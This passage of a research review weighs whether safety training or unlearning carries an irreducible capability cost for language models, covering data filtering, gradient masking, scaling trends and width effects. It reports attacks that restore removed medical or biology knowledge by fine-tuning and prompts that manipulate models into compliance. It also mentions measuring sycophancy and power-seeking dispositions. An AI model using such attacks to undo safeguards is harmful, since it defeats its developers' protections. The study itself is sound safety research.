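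In the largest models, filtering lowered scores on two medical examinations to about chance. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute, compared with about one thirtieth for document filtering. Rathi and Radford found no noticeable overall loss on benchmarks of the knowledge the models were meant to retain, although token filtering slightly lowered the biology score. Scores in other sciences and non-scientific subjects were unaffected.

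The small biology loss could have two causes. The classifier sometimes removes biology by mistake, as a gate on a finished model sometimes opens for the wrong input. Medical text also contains useful biology, so even a perfect classifier would remove some of it. Adding biology text from other sources might make up for this second cause, but the experiment didn't test that. Rathi and Radford found that stricter filters raised the loss on everything, including non-medical text. They argue that with enough compute a model can learn the kept subjects from the remaining text, so it would need longer training but wouldn't lose ability in those subjects.

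### Keeping the text but separating the knowledge

Filtering depends on labels, and labelling always misses some unwanted material. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) presents a method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), meant to make a model store the unwanted knowledge in one removable part. SGTM builds on an earlier technique, gradient routing.

A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is a stack of blocks, each containing attention heads and hidden units. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter transformer on English Wikipedia, reserving one of the 32 heads and 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in every block for biology. They treated the articles in three ways.

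The whole model processes each article labelled as biology, and the training algorithm calculates a change for every weight. It applies only the changes to the reserved part, so the article trains only those weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the algorithm switches the reserved part off, which trains the rest of the model to work without it. The remaining articles train every weight in the ordinary way. When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero, which removes the biology stored in them.

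The method also catches much of the material that the labels miss. Once the reserved part has begun to specialise, even unlabelled biology text tends to change it more than other text does. Shilov and colleagues measured this with a smaller model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They left 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After they zeroed the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 tokens of it, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount.

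Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two filters on Wikipedia. The weak filter dropped only biology articles, 3.7% of the text, and the strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. At any given loss on general subjects, SGTM had the highest loss on biology, so it gave the best trade-off of the three. But its final loss on general subjects was slightly higher than that of an ordinary model trained with the same compute. They equate the difference to 6% more compute in one part of the paper and 5% in another.

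Both filtered models, by contrast, finished with a lower general loss than the ordinary model, because they had spent the same compute on less biology and more of everything else. This complicates the 5% or 6% figure. If only general subjects matter, skipping biology produces a better model with the same compute. Measured against that model, filtering out biology has no penalty, and SGTM's penalty is more than 6%. If medicine and chemistry matter too, the comparison changes, because the model that skipped biology articles did worse on those subjects than the ordinary model.

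SGTM may reduce capability partly because it confines everything the model learns from biology articles to the reserved part. A model can learn grammar as well as zoology from an article on frogs, and a more selective method would let the rest of the model learn the grammar.

Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) attempted this with image generators in *Pristine Models*. They give the generator one branch for forbidden things, one for allowed things and a shared branch for everything else. A language model splits each caption between the branches. For a picture of a dark rifle on sand, the forbidden branch gets "a rifle" and the shared branch gets "a dark object on sand". After training, the developer detaches the forbidden branch. In a toy version with handwritten digits, the generator saw thick strokes only on the forbidden digits 5 to 9, but it could afterwards draw thick versions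 of 0 to 4.

The main test used ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, with 131 dog-related classes allowed and the other 869 forbidden. Accuracy in the table is the share of generated pictures in which a classifier recognised the requested object. Recall measures how much of the variety in real photographs the generated pictures cover.

| Architecture | Training | Accuracy, allowed | Recall, allowed | Accuracy, forbidden |
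|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMJiT | Allowed images only | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.00 |
| MMJiT | All images | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| MMJiT | Forbidden branch detached | 0.91 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Stable Diffusion | Allowed images only | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Stable Diffusion | All images | 0.82 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Stable Diffusion | Forbidden branch detached | 0.81 | 0.70 | 0.00 |

On the Stable Diffusion architecture, the branched model nearly matched the model trained on all images. Its accuracy was 0.01 lower, its recall was slightly higher, and it never produced a recognisable forbidden object. On MMJiT, it had the highest accuracy of the three models, but its recall showed that it recovered only about a quarter of the variety lost by training on allowed images alone. Someone measuring only accuracy would have seen a clear gain and missed the remaining loss of variety.

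This success, like SGTM's, shows that some of the loss from filtering is avoidable when the discarded data contain useful lessons. The experiment overstates the usual benefit, because the filtered model was trained without 87% of the classes, whereas developers who filter text for a language model typically remove a few per cent of it.

### Training a new model on an edited one

Distillation trains a new model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing one, the teacher. Lee and colleagues (2025) applied it to unlearning by suppressing some knowledge in a teacher, then training a student from scratch to imitate it. The suppressed knowledge may remain in the teacher's weights, but the student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so it should not inherit that knowledge.

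According to Rathi and Radford, a student trained this way can match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues describe the work as a proof of concept, with students of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 fine-tuning steps. The approach is a weaker test of an irreducible cost than filtering, because the student starts with new weights but learns from an edited model. If unlearning damaged the teacher's knowledge of chemistry, the student will learn from the teacher's flawed answers. A cost that persisted through distillation could therefore still come from damage to that particular teacher.

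### A direct test of entanglement

If editing reduces a model's capabilities because of shared structure, models with less of that structure should lose less when edited. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this prediction by building models with different amounts of shared structure, or entanglement. Earlier studies had kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method, so they couldn't separate the effect of entanglement from the effects of those changes.

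Wybitul and colleagues trained six models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. They used ordinary training first, then SGTM for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the steps, and left the reserved weights in place at the end. To check that this had worked, they compared the models' final-layer activity on biology articles with their activity on other articles. By all three measures they used, the two moved further apart as the share of SGTM steps rose. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fall roughly into an entangled group (0 to 40%) and a separated one (60 to 100%).

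They then made every model forget biology by three standard methods, trying several settings for each and repeating each setting five times. Weighted gradient ascent raises the model's loss on biology while training it to retain other subjects. Weight divergence regularisation trains the model only on the other subjects while pushing its weights away from their starting values. RMU steers the model's internal activity on biology text towards random directions while keeping its activity on other text where it was.

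Wybitul and colleagues compared the models where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4. Under gradient ascent and RMU, the most separated models lost about four times less on other subjects than the fully entangled model. Under weight divergence, they lost about 1.3 times less, and the error bars overlap. The model with 20% SGTM did as well as the separated group under RMU, which breaks the expected order.

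The effect also appeared in the subjects closest to biology (medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment), which none of the methods tried to protect. Under gradient ascent, the fully entangled model lost about four times as much in these subjects as the separated group. The order was the same under weight divergence, but the error ranges overlapped. There was no clear order under RMU.

This is the best evidence so far that entanglement causes some of the damage, since the data and the unlearning methods were the same for every model. But SGTM separates biology from other subjects and also gathers it into a small part of the network, so the design can't rule out that an unlearning method does less harm simply because its target is in one place. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that they could not change entanglement alone.

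The choice of method also mattered far more than the structure of the model. Under RMU, the losses on other subjects were about a hundred times smaller than under weight divergence, while separation reduced them by a factor of four at most. (RMU's forgetting is shallow, however. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, 50 steps of fine-tuning restored the biology that RMU had removed, compared with 350 steps for SGTM.)

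The starting point matters more for judging whether a cost is irreducible. The six models had different losses before unlearning, and Wybitul and colleagues measured each model's cost from its own starting loss. That is the right baseline for studying how entanglement affects unlearning, but it leaves out any capability the model lost while SGTM was separating its knowledge.

Suppose unlearning raises an ordinary model's loss on the subjects to be kept by 0.08, from 2.80 to 2.88, but raises a separated model's loss by only 0.02. If the separated model started at 2.83, it finishes at 2.85 and is better than the ordinary model. If it started at 2.87, it finishes at 2.89 and is worse, despite the smaller increase.

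Shilov and colleagues' figure of 5% or 6% more compute suggests that separation makes training less efficient, but it can't replace the missing measurement because it describes a model after its reserved weights were removed, whereas Wybitul and colleagues kept theirs. The target also makes the models hard to compare, because a rise of 0.4 from different starting points leaves them with different amounts of biology knowledge. Comparing all six models at the same final loss on biology, and measuring their final losses on other subjects against one ordinary model, would show whether the benefits of separation outweigh any loss of capability.

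### Removed, or moved somewhere else?

When retraining removes a loss in benchmark scores, it may introduce another burden, most clearly extra computation. O'Brien and colleagues' most compute-intensive filter took 0.83% as much computation to build and run as training the model did. That is a small addition for a team about to train a model, but a team that already has one must repeat the whole training run, which takes about 120 times as much computation as the filter.

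Filtering also uses resources that don't appear in the new model's training budget. O'Brien and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter model to write the list of filtering terms for their 6.9-billion-parameter model. Rathi and Radford used labels from Claude Sonnet 4, which is far more capable than any model they trained. A laboratory training the most capable model yet would have no stronger model to provide labels. Rathi and Radford recognise this problem, and their experiments suggest a partial solution, since a classifier trained on a weaker classifier's labels outperformed the weaker one. This worked when the labels were for single tokens, but not when they were for whole documents.

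Some of the cost may move to neighbouring subjects, such as biology in Rathi and Radford's models, and medicine and chemistry in Shilov and colleagues'. These losses are easy to miss in an average over dozens of subjects, but a theory of entanglement would predict them. A study that tests only distant subjects therefore can't show whether retraining has removed the cost.

Retraining may also meet a narrower target than the developer needs. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models questions together with a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models answered well because they could use biology from the abstract that they had never learned in training. To prevent this, the researchers added circuit breaking, a post-hoc method with its own side effects. Even the combination failed when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and supplied the abstract. If the target includes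 resistance to such attacks, none of these models meets it, so their near-zero capability cost doesn't establish the minimum cost of meeting that target.

Finally, the developer must know before training begins what to remove. Some dangers become known only after a model is finished, so Sundara Rajan and colleagues present their method as a complement to unlearning.

### When missing text makes a model harder to control

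The strongest evidence that the cost moves to a later stage of training concerns toxic language. Rathi and Radford report that Longpre and colleagues (2024) and Li and colleagues (2025) both found that reducing toxic text in pretraining can make it harder to train a model to respond properly to toxic requests afterwards. Models that had seen less toxic text were also worse at telling whether new text was toxic. Filtering therefore made the original model less toxic but weakened an ability that later safety training depends on.

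This is a real loss of capability, since developers want models to recognise abuse. The task itself doesn't require the loss, because a system could recognise toxic text perfectly and never write any. But a model has to learn to tell toxic text from other text, and filtering removes the examples it would learn from. The loss comes from the limited data, as do the memorisation floors for learners with too few examples, although nobody has proved a lower bound here.

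Rathi and Radford checked whether filtering medicine had the same effect. They fine-tuned their largest chat-trained models to refuse common medical questions while still answering ordinary requests. They repeated this with three random seeds and tested the models on new questions. The model trained with token removal refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained with loss masking refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

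So whether leaving text out of training harms later alignment depends on what is missing and how the developer removes it. Rathi and Radford suggest that a model trained without medical text can learn to use unfamiliar words as a cue to refuse. Toxic text gives no such cue, because it is mostly ordinary words used to hurt someone.

In a further test that supports this explanation, Rathi and Radford trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activity to see what the models could distinguish. The filtered models separated medical from non-medical words almost as well as the unfiltered one, but had trouble telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it discuss headaches while refusing to discuss epidemics.

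### Knowledge and dispositions

The filtering and separation experiments above concern what a model knows or can depict, but most of the alignment tax comes from changing how a model behaves, for example by making it refuse harmful requests or follow instructions. The success of filtering therefore doesn't show that the 31-point loss in reasoning from Huang and colleagues' refusal training would disappear if a model learned to refuse during pretraining. Facts about a virus occur in a small and fairly recognisable part of the training text, but no similar set of documents determines whether a model is honest, so a developer who wants honesty must add or relabel text as well as remove some.

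O'Brien and colleagues make a similar distinction. They suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but fails for propensities such as toxicity or compliance with harmful requests, which require a certain style of response and little information. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues (2025), one trained on ordinary data and the other on data filtered to remove toxic and harmful text.

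The two models performed about equally on the same four general tests as before, so there was again no visible capability cost. But the filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning on harmful answers, and on average it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt containing examples of compliance. Because the filtered model's behaviour wasn't robust, its similar test scores can't show that robust behaviour has no capability cost. O'Brien and colleagues add that results from models this small may not hold for larger ones.

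An older approach keeps undesirable text in the training data and labels it. Rathi and Radford cite Korbak and colleagues (2023) among the researchers who changed pretraining to encourage aligned behaviour, for example by adding toxicity markers or training on text along with human feedback. In principle this avoids the difficulty that Longpre and Li found, since the model is still trained on examples of what it should avoid. A fair measure of the approach's capability cost would compare it with ordinary pretraining on the same text and with the same compute, at a stated level of behaviour.

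More recent work, including Tice and colleagues (2026), looks at stories about misaligned AI, which a model might learn to imitate. One proposal is to include fewer of them in the training data. Rathi and Radford expect their findings on filtering to extend to dispositions such as misalignment, but they tested only medicine. O'Brien and colleagues' results with the toxicity-filtered model give some reason to doubt that they will. A disposition can draw on text from every part of the training set, so a filter strong enough to prevent it might have to remove much more than 8% of the documents. The retain scores in these experiments don't show how much capability a model would lose as a result.

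## What would the trend across model sizes show?

Most models trained from scratch to study capability costs are far smaller than the ones people use, and the cost could shrink, grow or stay the same in larger models. The trend would help show whether there is a floor that no budget can remove. If the cost of reaching a fixed behaviour target falls to zero as models grow, the task itself can't be causing it. If the cost levels off above zero, the behaviour may conflict with the capability, or the method may do the same avoidable damage at every size.

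### Why a larger model might lose less

Young's geometric theory predicts that part of the alignment tax disappears in larger models and part remains. Size here means the width *d*, which is how many numbers a model uses to represent each token at a given layer. Safety and each capability are directions in this *d*-dimensional space, and a capability's direction is the one along which a small shift in the representation raises its score fastest. A shift of one unit towards safety changes a capability by cos α, where α is the angle between their directions.

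Young's tax rate for that capability is cos² α, the squared projection of one direction onto the other. If the capability directions are nearly at right angles to one another, the overall rate τ is roughly the sum of the separate rates.

The theory gives two reasons why features overlap. Persuasive writing may overlap with manipulation because both rely on modelling a reader's beliefs, and Young expects this kind of overlap to remain in a model of any width. Translation has no such connection to safety, but it can still overlap with safety features by accident, because a model stores more features than it has dimensions and their directions can't all be at right angles.

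Young treats the accidental overlaps as random. The squared coordinates of a direction of length 1 add up to 1, so each of the *d* squared coordinates averages 1/*d*. The squared projection of a random direction onto the safety direction therefore averages 1/*d* too. With *m′* unrelated capabilities,

*τ* ≈ *τ*₀ + *m′*/*d*,

where *τ*₀ is the part that the data fix and *m′*/*d* comes from crowding. Suppose *τ*₀ is 0.05 and *m′* is 400. The last column of the table applies the earlier formula, √(1 − τ), for the share of the largest possible safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged.

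| Width | Crowding part | Tax rate | Safety gain available at no cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 0.098 | 0.148 | 92.3% |
| 8,192 | 0.049 | 0.099 | 94.9% |
| 16,384 | 0.024 | 0.074 | 96.2% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.050 | 97.5% |

Young proposes plotting each task's tax rate against model width. A rate that keeps falling would mean that larger models solve the problem, while a plateau would mean that the trade-off is fundamental. Young expects the rate to fall for arithmetic and translation, and to level off for persuasive writing and chemistry.

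The example assumes that *m′*, the number of unrelated capabilities, stays at 400. If that number doubles whenever the model's width doubles, the crowding part stays at 0.098 and the total rate at 0.148 at every width. The total would then level off for reasons other than a conflict between safety and capability. Young recognises this case. Plotting tasks separately avoids the problem, because the rate for one unrelated capability still averages 1/*d*.

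But the rate for any single capability is noisy. If the directions are random and independent at each width, an unrelated capability has about a 39% chance of showing a higher rate after the width doubles, so researchers would need to average over many tasks or training runs to see the decline.

### A tax rate is not a capability cost

A clear plateau in Young's rate wouldn't show that capability cost also plateaus. In the last row of the table, the rate never falls below 0.05, yet a developer can obtain 97.5% of the largest possible safety gain without losing any capability. Whenever the rate is below 1, a developer can change behaviour to some extent without losing capability. The fixed part of the rate reduces capability only when the behaviour target requires a larger change than that.

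Squaring also removes the sign, so the tax rate doesn't show whether safety and capability conflict. A unit shift towards safety raises the capability by 0.5 when the angle between them is 60 degrees and lowers it by 0.5 when the angle is 120 degrees, but the tax rate is 0.25 in both cases. Young has a separate result for cases where the two help each other, but still describes a rate of 1 as meaning that any safety gain requires a capability loss. Under the theory's own definitions, the rate is also 1 when safety and a capability point in exactly the same direction, in which case they rise together.

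The damage isn't proportional to the rate either. A shift straight along the safety direction changes a capability by cos α, which is the square root of the rate. Capabilities with rates of 0.25 and 0.01 would therefore change by 0.5 and 0.1, a ratio of 5, whereas Young's prediction that losses will be proportional to the rates implies a ratio of 25. By this calculation, the rates could at best rank the losses correctly, and only if every overlap is a conflict.

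Young acknowledges that the theory assumes linear directions and describes only small changes to a model. A large change could rotate the directions. The theory also takes the cap on change as given, so it doesn't predict how far developers can safely shift a larger model.

The claim that data alone fix *τ*₀ is also doubtful. Young argues that no new architecture could separate persuasion from manipulation, because the overlap lies in the task. But Wybitul and colleagues trained six models on the same Wikipedia text and found that the training method changed how much the models' activity on biology overlapped with their activity on other subjects. Biology is not a safety direction, but the result shows that the same data can produce different amounts of overlap.

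Young leaves the experiments to future work, and there seems to be no published test of the scaling prediction. The paper shows that the theory fits earlier findings. For example, one method that keeps safety updates away from general abilities reduced scores by less than 1% on most benchmarks and by up to 2.67% on mathematics and coding, which Young suggests may overlap more with safety. Young doesn't count this fit as evidence, since any theory with an adjustable amount of overlap would fit these findings too.

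Researchers would also need to decide before the test which tasks belong in which group. Young expects the tax on arithmetic to fall with width, but suggests that safety training damaged reasoning so badly in the experiments of Huang and colleagues because step-by-step reasoning shares structure with the decision whether to comply. A mathematics benchmark uses both arithmetic and step-by-step reasoning, so unless its group is fixed beforehand, the theory could fit either a decline or a plateau in the tax.

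### Telling a plateau from a slow decline

Suppose researchers measure capability costs of 4.0, 3.0, 2.5 and 2.25 points at four model sizes, each with twice as many parameters as the last. These measurements exactly fit a cost that approaches a floor of 2 points, with the excess above the floor halving at each step. But if each measurement has an error of about 0.3 points, they are also consistent with a cost that falls by 20% at each step towards zero, since that curve is within about 0.2 points of every measurement.

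| Size | Floor of 2 | Starts at 4.0, falls 20% per step | Starts at 3.7, falls 13% per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 3.70 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.20 | 3.22 |
| 3 | 2.50 | 2.56 | 2.80 |
| 4 | 2.25 | 2.05 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 2.13 | 1.64 | 2.12 |
| 6 | 2.06 | 1.31 | 1.84 |

Two more sizes would separate the first two curves. At the sixth size, the floor curve gives a capability cost of 2.06 points and the 20% decline gives 1.31, a difference of two and a half times the error. But the third curve, which starts slightly lower and falls by 13% per step, stays within about 0.3 points of the floor curve at all six sizes, so it would also fit. Ruling out every steady decline would take smaller errors as well as more sizes. With errors of 0.1 points, no steady decline would fit the six values.

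Adding larger models to the trend takes a lot of compute. Developers often train on about 20 tokens per parameter, so a model with four times as many parameters also trains on four times as many tokens and takes about 16 times as much compute. Repeating each run to reduce the error multiplies the compute further.

Canale calculates that if a measured quantity follows *aN*^α, where *N* is the size of the model, researchers must measure each value to within about 11% to estimate α to within 0.1 from five sizes spread over a hundredfold range. For a capability cost of 2 points, that is 0.22 points. But the standard error for a comparison of two similar models on GPQA, as calculated earlier, was 3.2 points.

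Canale also proves that when a quantity is a sum of power laws with different exponents, its slope on a logarithmic plot rises with size. Canale warns that small models can therefore make future burdens look too light. The same result applies to Young's formula, which adds a constant (an exponent of 0) to a term that falls as 1/*d* (an exponent of −1). In the numerical example, the tax rate falls from 0.148 to 0.099 over the first doubling of width. Someone who extended that trend to a width of 65,536 would miss the plateau at 0.05 and predict a rate of 0.030, while the formula gives 0.056.

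The unit of measurement can also create or remove a plateau. Suppose a model's removable loss, the part that further training could remove, is inversely proportional to the tenth root of compute. If changing a small model's behaviour raises its removable loss from 1.0 to 1.1, the model needs 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times as much compute to make up the difference. A larger model whose removable loss rises from 0.5 to 0.6 needs 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2, times as much. The effect is 0.1 at both sizes when measured in loss, but more than doubles when measured in compute. Canale recommends converting capability losses into compute and allowing negative values, since some models improve.

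### A tax on small models, a bonus on large ones

The best-known result on size comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), in which Bai and colleagues trained models of several sizes on human preferences. The smaller models got worse on a wide variety of tests. The models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did better than before when the prompt contained no worked examples, and just as well as before when it contained some.

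The difference between the two kinds of prompt suggests that the bonus was partly elicitation, because preference training may teach a model to work out the form of an answer without worked examples. Even without the bonus, the capability loss at the two larger sizes was about zero on these tests. This is strong evidence against an irreducible loss for this target and these abilities, and the small models' losses must have come from something that greater size could fix.

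Bai and colleagues also found that preference training improved the programming scores of models that had first been trained on code, presumably because they followed instructions better. But even the largest InstructGPT model, with 175 billion parameters, lost points on reading and translation tests. Mixing pretraining text into its training recovered most but not all of the loss.

In an early experiment, Askell and colleagues used a long prompt to make models helpful and harmless. Large models kept most of their scores, but Canale notes that the loss on LAMBADA didn't depend on model size. This result is weak evidence of an irreducible loss because it comes from one test and one prompt. LAMBADA tests whether models can predict the last word of a passage, so a prompt full of conversations may set up the wrong kind of text, and a different prompt might avoid the loss.

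Differences in training can also look like effects of model size. *aiXamine* (2026) compared models of different sizes within families that share an architecture and a training recipe, and concluded that a model's safety profile depends on the alignment strategy and not on scale alone. Although it did not measure capability lost through alignment, its finding is a reason to use the same training recipe at every size, or to tune the recipe equally well at each.

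### Suppressing medicine at four sizes

The closest recent study to the required experiment is *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026). Glarou and Jaggi wanted a model that lacks medical knowledge and is hard to retrain on it. Like Rathi and Radford, whose token filter became more effective as models grew, they trained on educational web pages and treated biology as the subject closest to medicine that the model should keep. They trained models from scratch with 113 million, 224 million, 521 million and 1,030 million parameters.

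Like ordinary filtering, DETER first removed the documents that a classifier rated most medical, up to 20% of all tokens. Every 50 training steps, it also took one step that raised the model's loss on some of the removed documents. This step made the model worse at predicting medical text, and the ordinary steps in between repaired damage to its performance on other subjects.

The table gives the rise in loss on correct answers to medical and biology questions, compared with an unfiltered model of the same size. A rise of 0.4 means that, on average, the model gives each token of a correct answer about two thirds of the probability that the unfiltered model gives it. The last column gives the amount of fine-tuning on medical papers that a DETER model needs to predict such papers as well as the unfiltered model does, divided by the amount the filtered model needs.

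| Parameters | Filtering: medicine | Filtering: biology | DETER: medicine | DETER: biology | Fine-tuning needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113M | 1.39 | 0.49 | 3.94 | 1.01 | 3.1× |
| 224M | 1.24 | 0.30 | 4.19 | 0.73 | 4.1× |
| 521M | 1.37 | 0.40 | 4.79 | 0.70 | 13.5× |
| 1,030M | 1.27 | 0.44 | 4.09 | 0.59 | 20.4× |

With plain filtering, the biology cost stays between 0.3 and 0.5 and shows no clear trend over a ninefold increase in model size. The filter itself could explain this apparent plateau. Glarou and Jaggi set it to catch 99% of medical documents, and at that setting fewer than half of the documents it removes are medical. Every model therefore trains without a good deal of non-medical text, probably including biology, and making the model larger doesn't restore it.

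DETER's biology loss fell from 1.01 to 0.59 as the models grew, while its resistance to fine-tuning rose. The biology loss was 26% of the medical loss at the smallest size and 14% at the largest. For plain filtering, the ratio was 35% at both ends and lower in between. The ratio is only a rough guide, because the two methods changed medical knowledge by different amounts, but it suggests that the steady loss from filtering isn't a limit on every method.

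The trend is harder to interpret at the largest model size because Glarou and Jaggi reduced the suppression strength there from 5 to 3 to keep general performance comparable. Some of the fall in biology cost from 0.70 to 0.59 may come from the weaker suppression. They also pretrained each model only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown.

In a separate experiment on the three smaller sizes, Glarou and Jaggi avoided the problem of a single setting by varying the strength of suppression. For each size, they plotted the fine-tuning needed to recover medical knowledge against the rise in general loss. The trade-off improved as the models grew, so a larger model could be made to require more fine-tuning at the same rise in general loss. However, they measured general loss on ordinary web text, so the curves don't show what happened to biology, where most of the damage occurred.

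The best settings also changed with model size. At 521 million parameters, suppressing medicine from the start of pretraining gave a biology cost of 0.70, compared with 1.02 when suppression began 60% of the way through. The early start kept about 85% of the resistance at that size, but only 60% at 224 million parameters. A laboratory that chose its settings on small models and kept them for larger ones could find a trend that reflects outdated settings.

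The optimiser setup made a far larger difference than model size. Optimisers, the algorithms that update a model's weights, keep running averages of past updates. Glarou and Jaggi normally kept separate averages for learning and for suppression. When they shared the averages in models trained with AdamW, a common optimiser, the rise in loss on biology abstracts went from 0.75 to 14.13 at 113 million parameters and from 2.02 to 54.10 at 224 million. The general loss was about the same either way. They used stronger suppression at the larger size, especially with shared averages. Someone who had tried only the shared version could have concluded that suppression does enormous damage to biology performance and that the damage grows with size.

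The behaviour target was also modest. The largest DETER model regained the unfiltered model's performance on medical papers after fine-tuning on 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of its pretraining total. The favourable trend may not hold for a target that requires much stronger resistance, or for models with more than a billion parameters.

### Effort to align is a different quantity

Canale's study covers the widest range of sizes, using open Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Canale published the analysis plan before seeing the results. The study measures how much training it takes to correct a behaviour, not how much capability the correction removes.

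Canale used the same recipe to train a small add-on to the model at every size, and counted the examples needed to bring a behaviour to a fixed target. For truthfulness, the target was choosing the false answer on at most 10% of questions. For "stated dispositions", the target was giving a risky answer, such as one that favours seeking power, on at most 5%.

The compute needed to correct false answers grew as *N*^−0.05, so it hardly depended on size. For risky dispositions it grew as *N*^0.48. Each example takes compute in proportion to *N*, so a model ten times as large needed about 9% as many examples to correct false answers and 30% as many to correct dispositions. For sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a view the user has stated, the exponent was 0.89, with too much uncertainty to say whether the effort grew more slowly than the model. (A reanalysis of classifiers trained to resist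 attacks gave 0.60.)

The study used capability only as a pass-or-fail check. A run succeeded only if the model's MMLU score stayed within 2 points of its starting score. A loss of 0.1 points and a loss of 1.9 both passed, so the exponents can't show whether capability loss rises or falls with model size. The successful runs do put an upper bound on the loss, at 2 points on that one test. The smallest model succeeded in only one of its six runs on truthfulness and dispositions because it lost too much capability during the correction, which resembles the losses in small models in 2022.

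The study also shows how much a size trend can depend on a few training runs. Under the original plan, Canale trained the 72-billion-parameter model only once for sycophancy, and that run needed far more examples than the trend predicted. The exponent fitted to models of 7 billion parameters and above was 1.22, which made larger models look increasingly hard to correct. Canale then added two more runs at 72 billion, and both met the target quickly. The exponent dropped to 0.93.

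The result also depended on how the target was defined. Untrained models gave fewer false answers as they grew, from 53% at the smallest size to 12% at the largest, so the largest model was already close to the 10% target. When Canale required each model to halve its own starting rate, the exponent for truthfulness rose from 0.09 to 0.57. (The 0.09 figure uses the original target with a slightly different rule for when a run meets it.) A study of capability cost would face the same problem. If larger models start closer to the target, they need less change, and their capability cost may fall even if each unit of change does just as much damage.

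For truthfulness and dispositions, the slopes rose with model size within the range tested, so the average over all seven models may poorly predict the slopes for larger ones. Canale also points out that the exponents describe only current methods.

### Does dividing by width remove the tax?

Amin (2026), in *Lying Is Just a Phase*, makes the stronger claim that the alignment tax is an artefact of ignoring model width. Across eight base models from the Pythia family, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, scores on HellaSwag rose while scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, tended to fall. The correlation between the two was −0.989, but it became +0.963 when Amin divided both scores by the width of the model. The correlation also changed from negative to positive in four other families.

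The division would produce this result even if width had no effect. Suppose four models have widths 1, 2, 4 and 8 times that of the smallest. From smallest to largest, their reasoning scores rise steadily from 30 to 60 and their truthfulness scores fall steadily from 26 to 20.

| Relative width | Reasoning | Truthfulness | Reasoning ÷ width | Truthfulness ÷ width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 26 | 30.0 | 26.0 |
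| 2 | 40 | 24 | 20.0 | 12.0 |
| 4 | 50 | 22 | 12.5 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 60 | 20 | 7.5 | 2.5 |

The two original scores have a correlation of −1, which changes to +0.99 when both are divided by model width. Width grows eightfold while neither score changes by more than a factor of two, so both divided scores fall as width grows. Dividing by any other quantity that grows as quickly would also make both fall. The wider models are still less truthful than the narrow ones. Amin acknowledges that a shared, growing denominator can create a false positive correlation, and relies on a second experiment for independent support.

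That experiment compared how similarly a model represents prompts about reasoning and prompts about truthfulness. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the similarity fell from 0.725 inside the model to 0.639 at the output, and a wider output layer raised it to 0.805. At 410 million and 2.8 billion parameters, the ordinary output layer increased the similarity. This is some evidence of a bottleneck at one size, but similar representations don't guarantee higher scores on either test.

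Amin compares base models of different sizes, none of which had been trained to be more truthful or safer, so the correlation doesn't measure a capability cost. A falling TruthfulQA score shows that the larger models in a family answered that test less truthfully, but not how much capability a given model would lose if a developer made it more truthful. Amin's comparison of two generations of Qwen models has a similar limit. The newer generation didn't show the conflict that appeared in a 1.5-billion-parameter model from the older one, but, as Amin points out, the developers had changed several parts of the training recipe.

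Width could still matter, as Young's theory predicts. To test this directly, researchers could train models of different widths but equal parameter counts on the same text, give them all the same safety training, and compare their capability losses at an equal level of safety. If Young is right about crowding and the models have the same capabilities, doubling the width should halve the part of the tax rate that comes from unrelated abilities.

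## How did earlier claims of intrinsic trade-offs in machine learning fare?

Since 2018, researchers who study image classifiers have argued about whether a particular change in behaviour unavoidably reduces capability. Their debate has gone further than the one about language models. It includes a proof of a conflict, a reply based on measurements of real images, years of progress in reducing the loss of capability, and an estimated ceiling.

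The debate concerns adversarial examples, which are pictures altered so slightly that people hardly notice, but which a classifier gets wrong. A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures it labels correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share it labels correctly whichever permitted alteration an attacker chooses. The usual defence, adversarial training, alters training pictures to fool the classifier and trains it to label them correctly.

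Most of the evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes such as horse, ship and truck. The attacker may usually change each colour value by up to 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. The behaviour target is robust accuracy, and the capability cost is the loss of clean accuracy.

### A conflict built into the data

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no classifier can be both robust and accurate. Each example belongs to a positive or a negative class. One strong feature is +1 or −1 and matches the class 95% of the time. Many weak features scatter widely around a small positive number in the positive class and around the negative of that number in the negative class.

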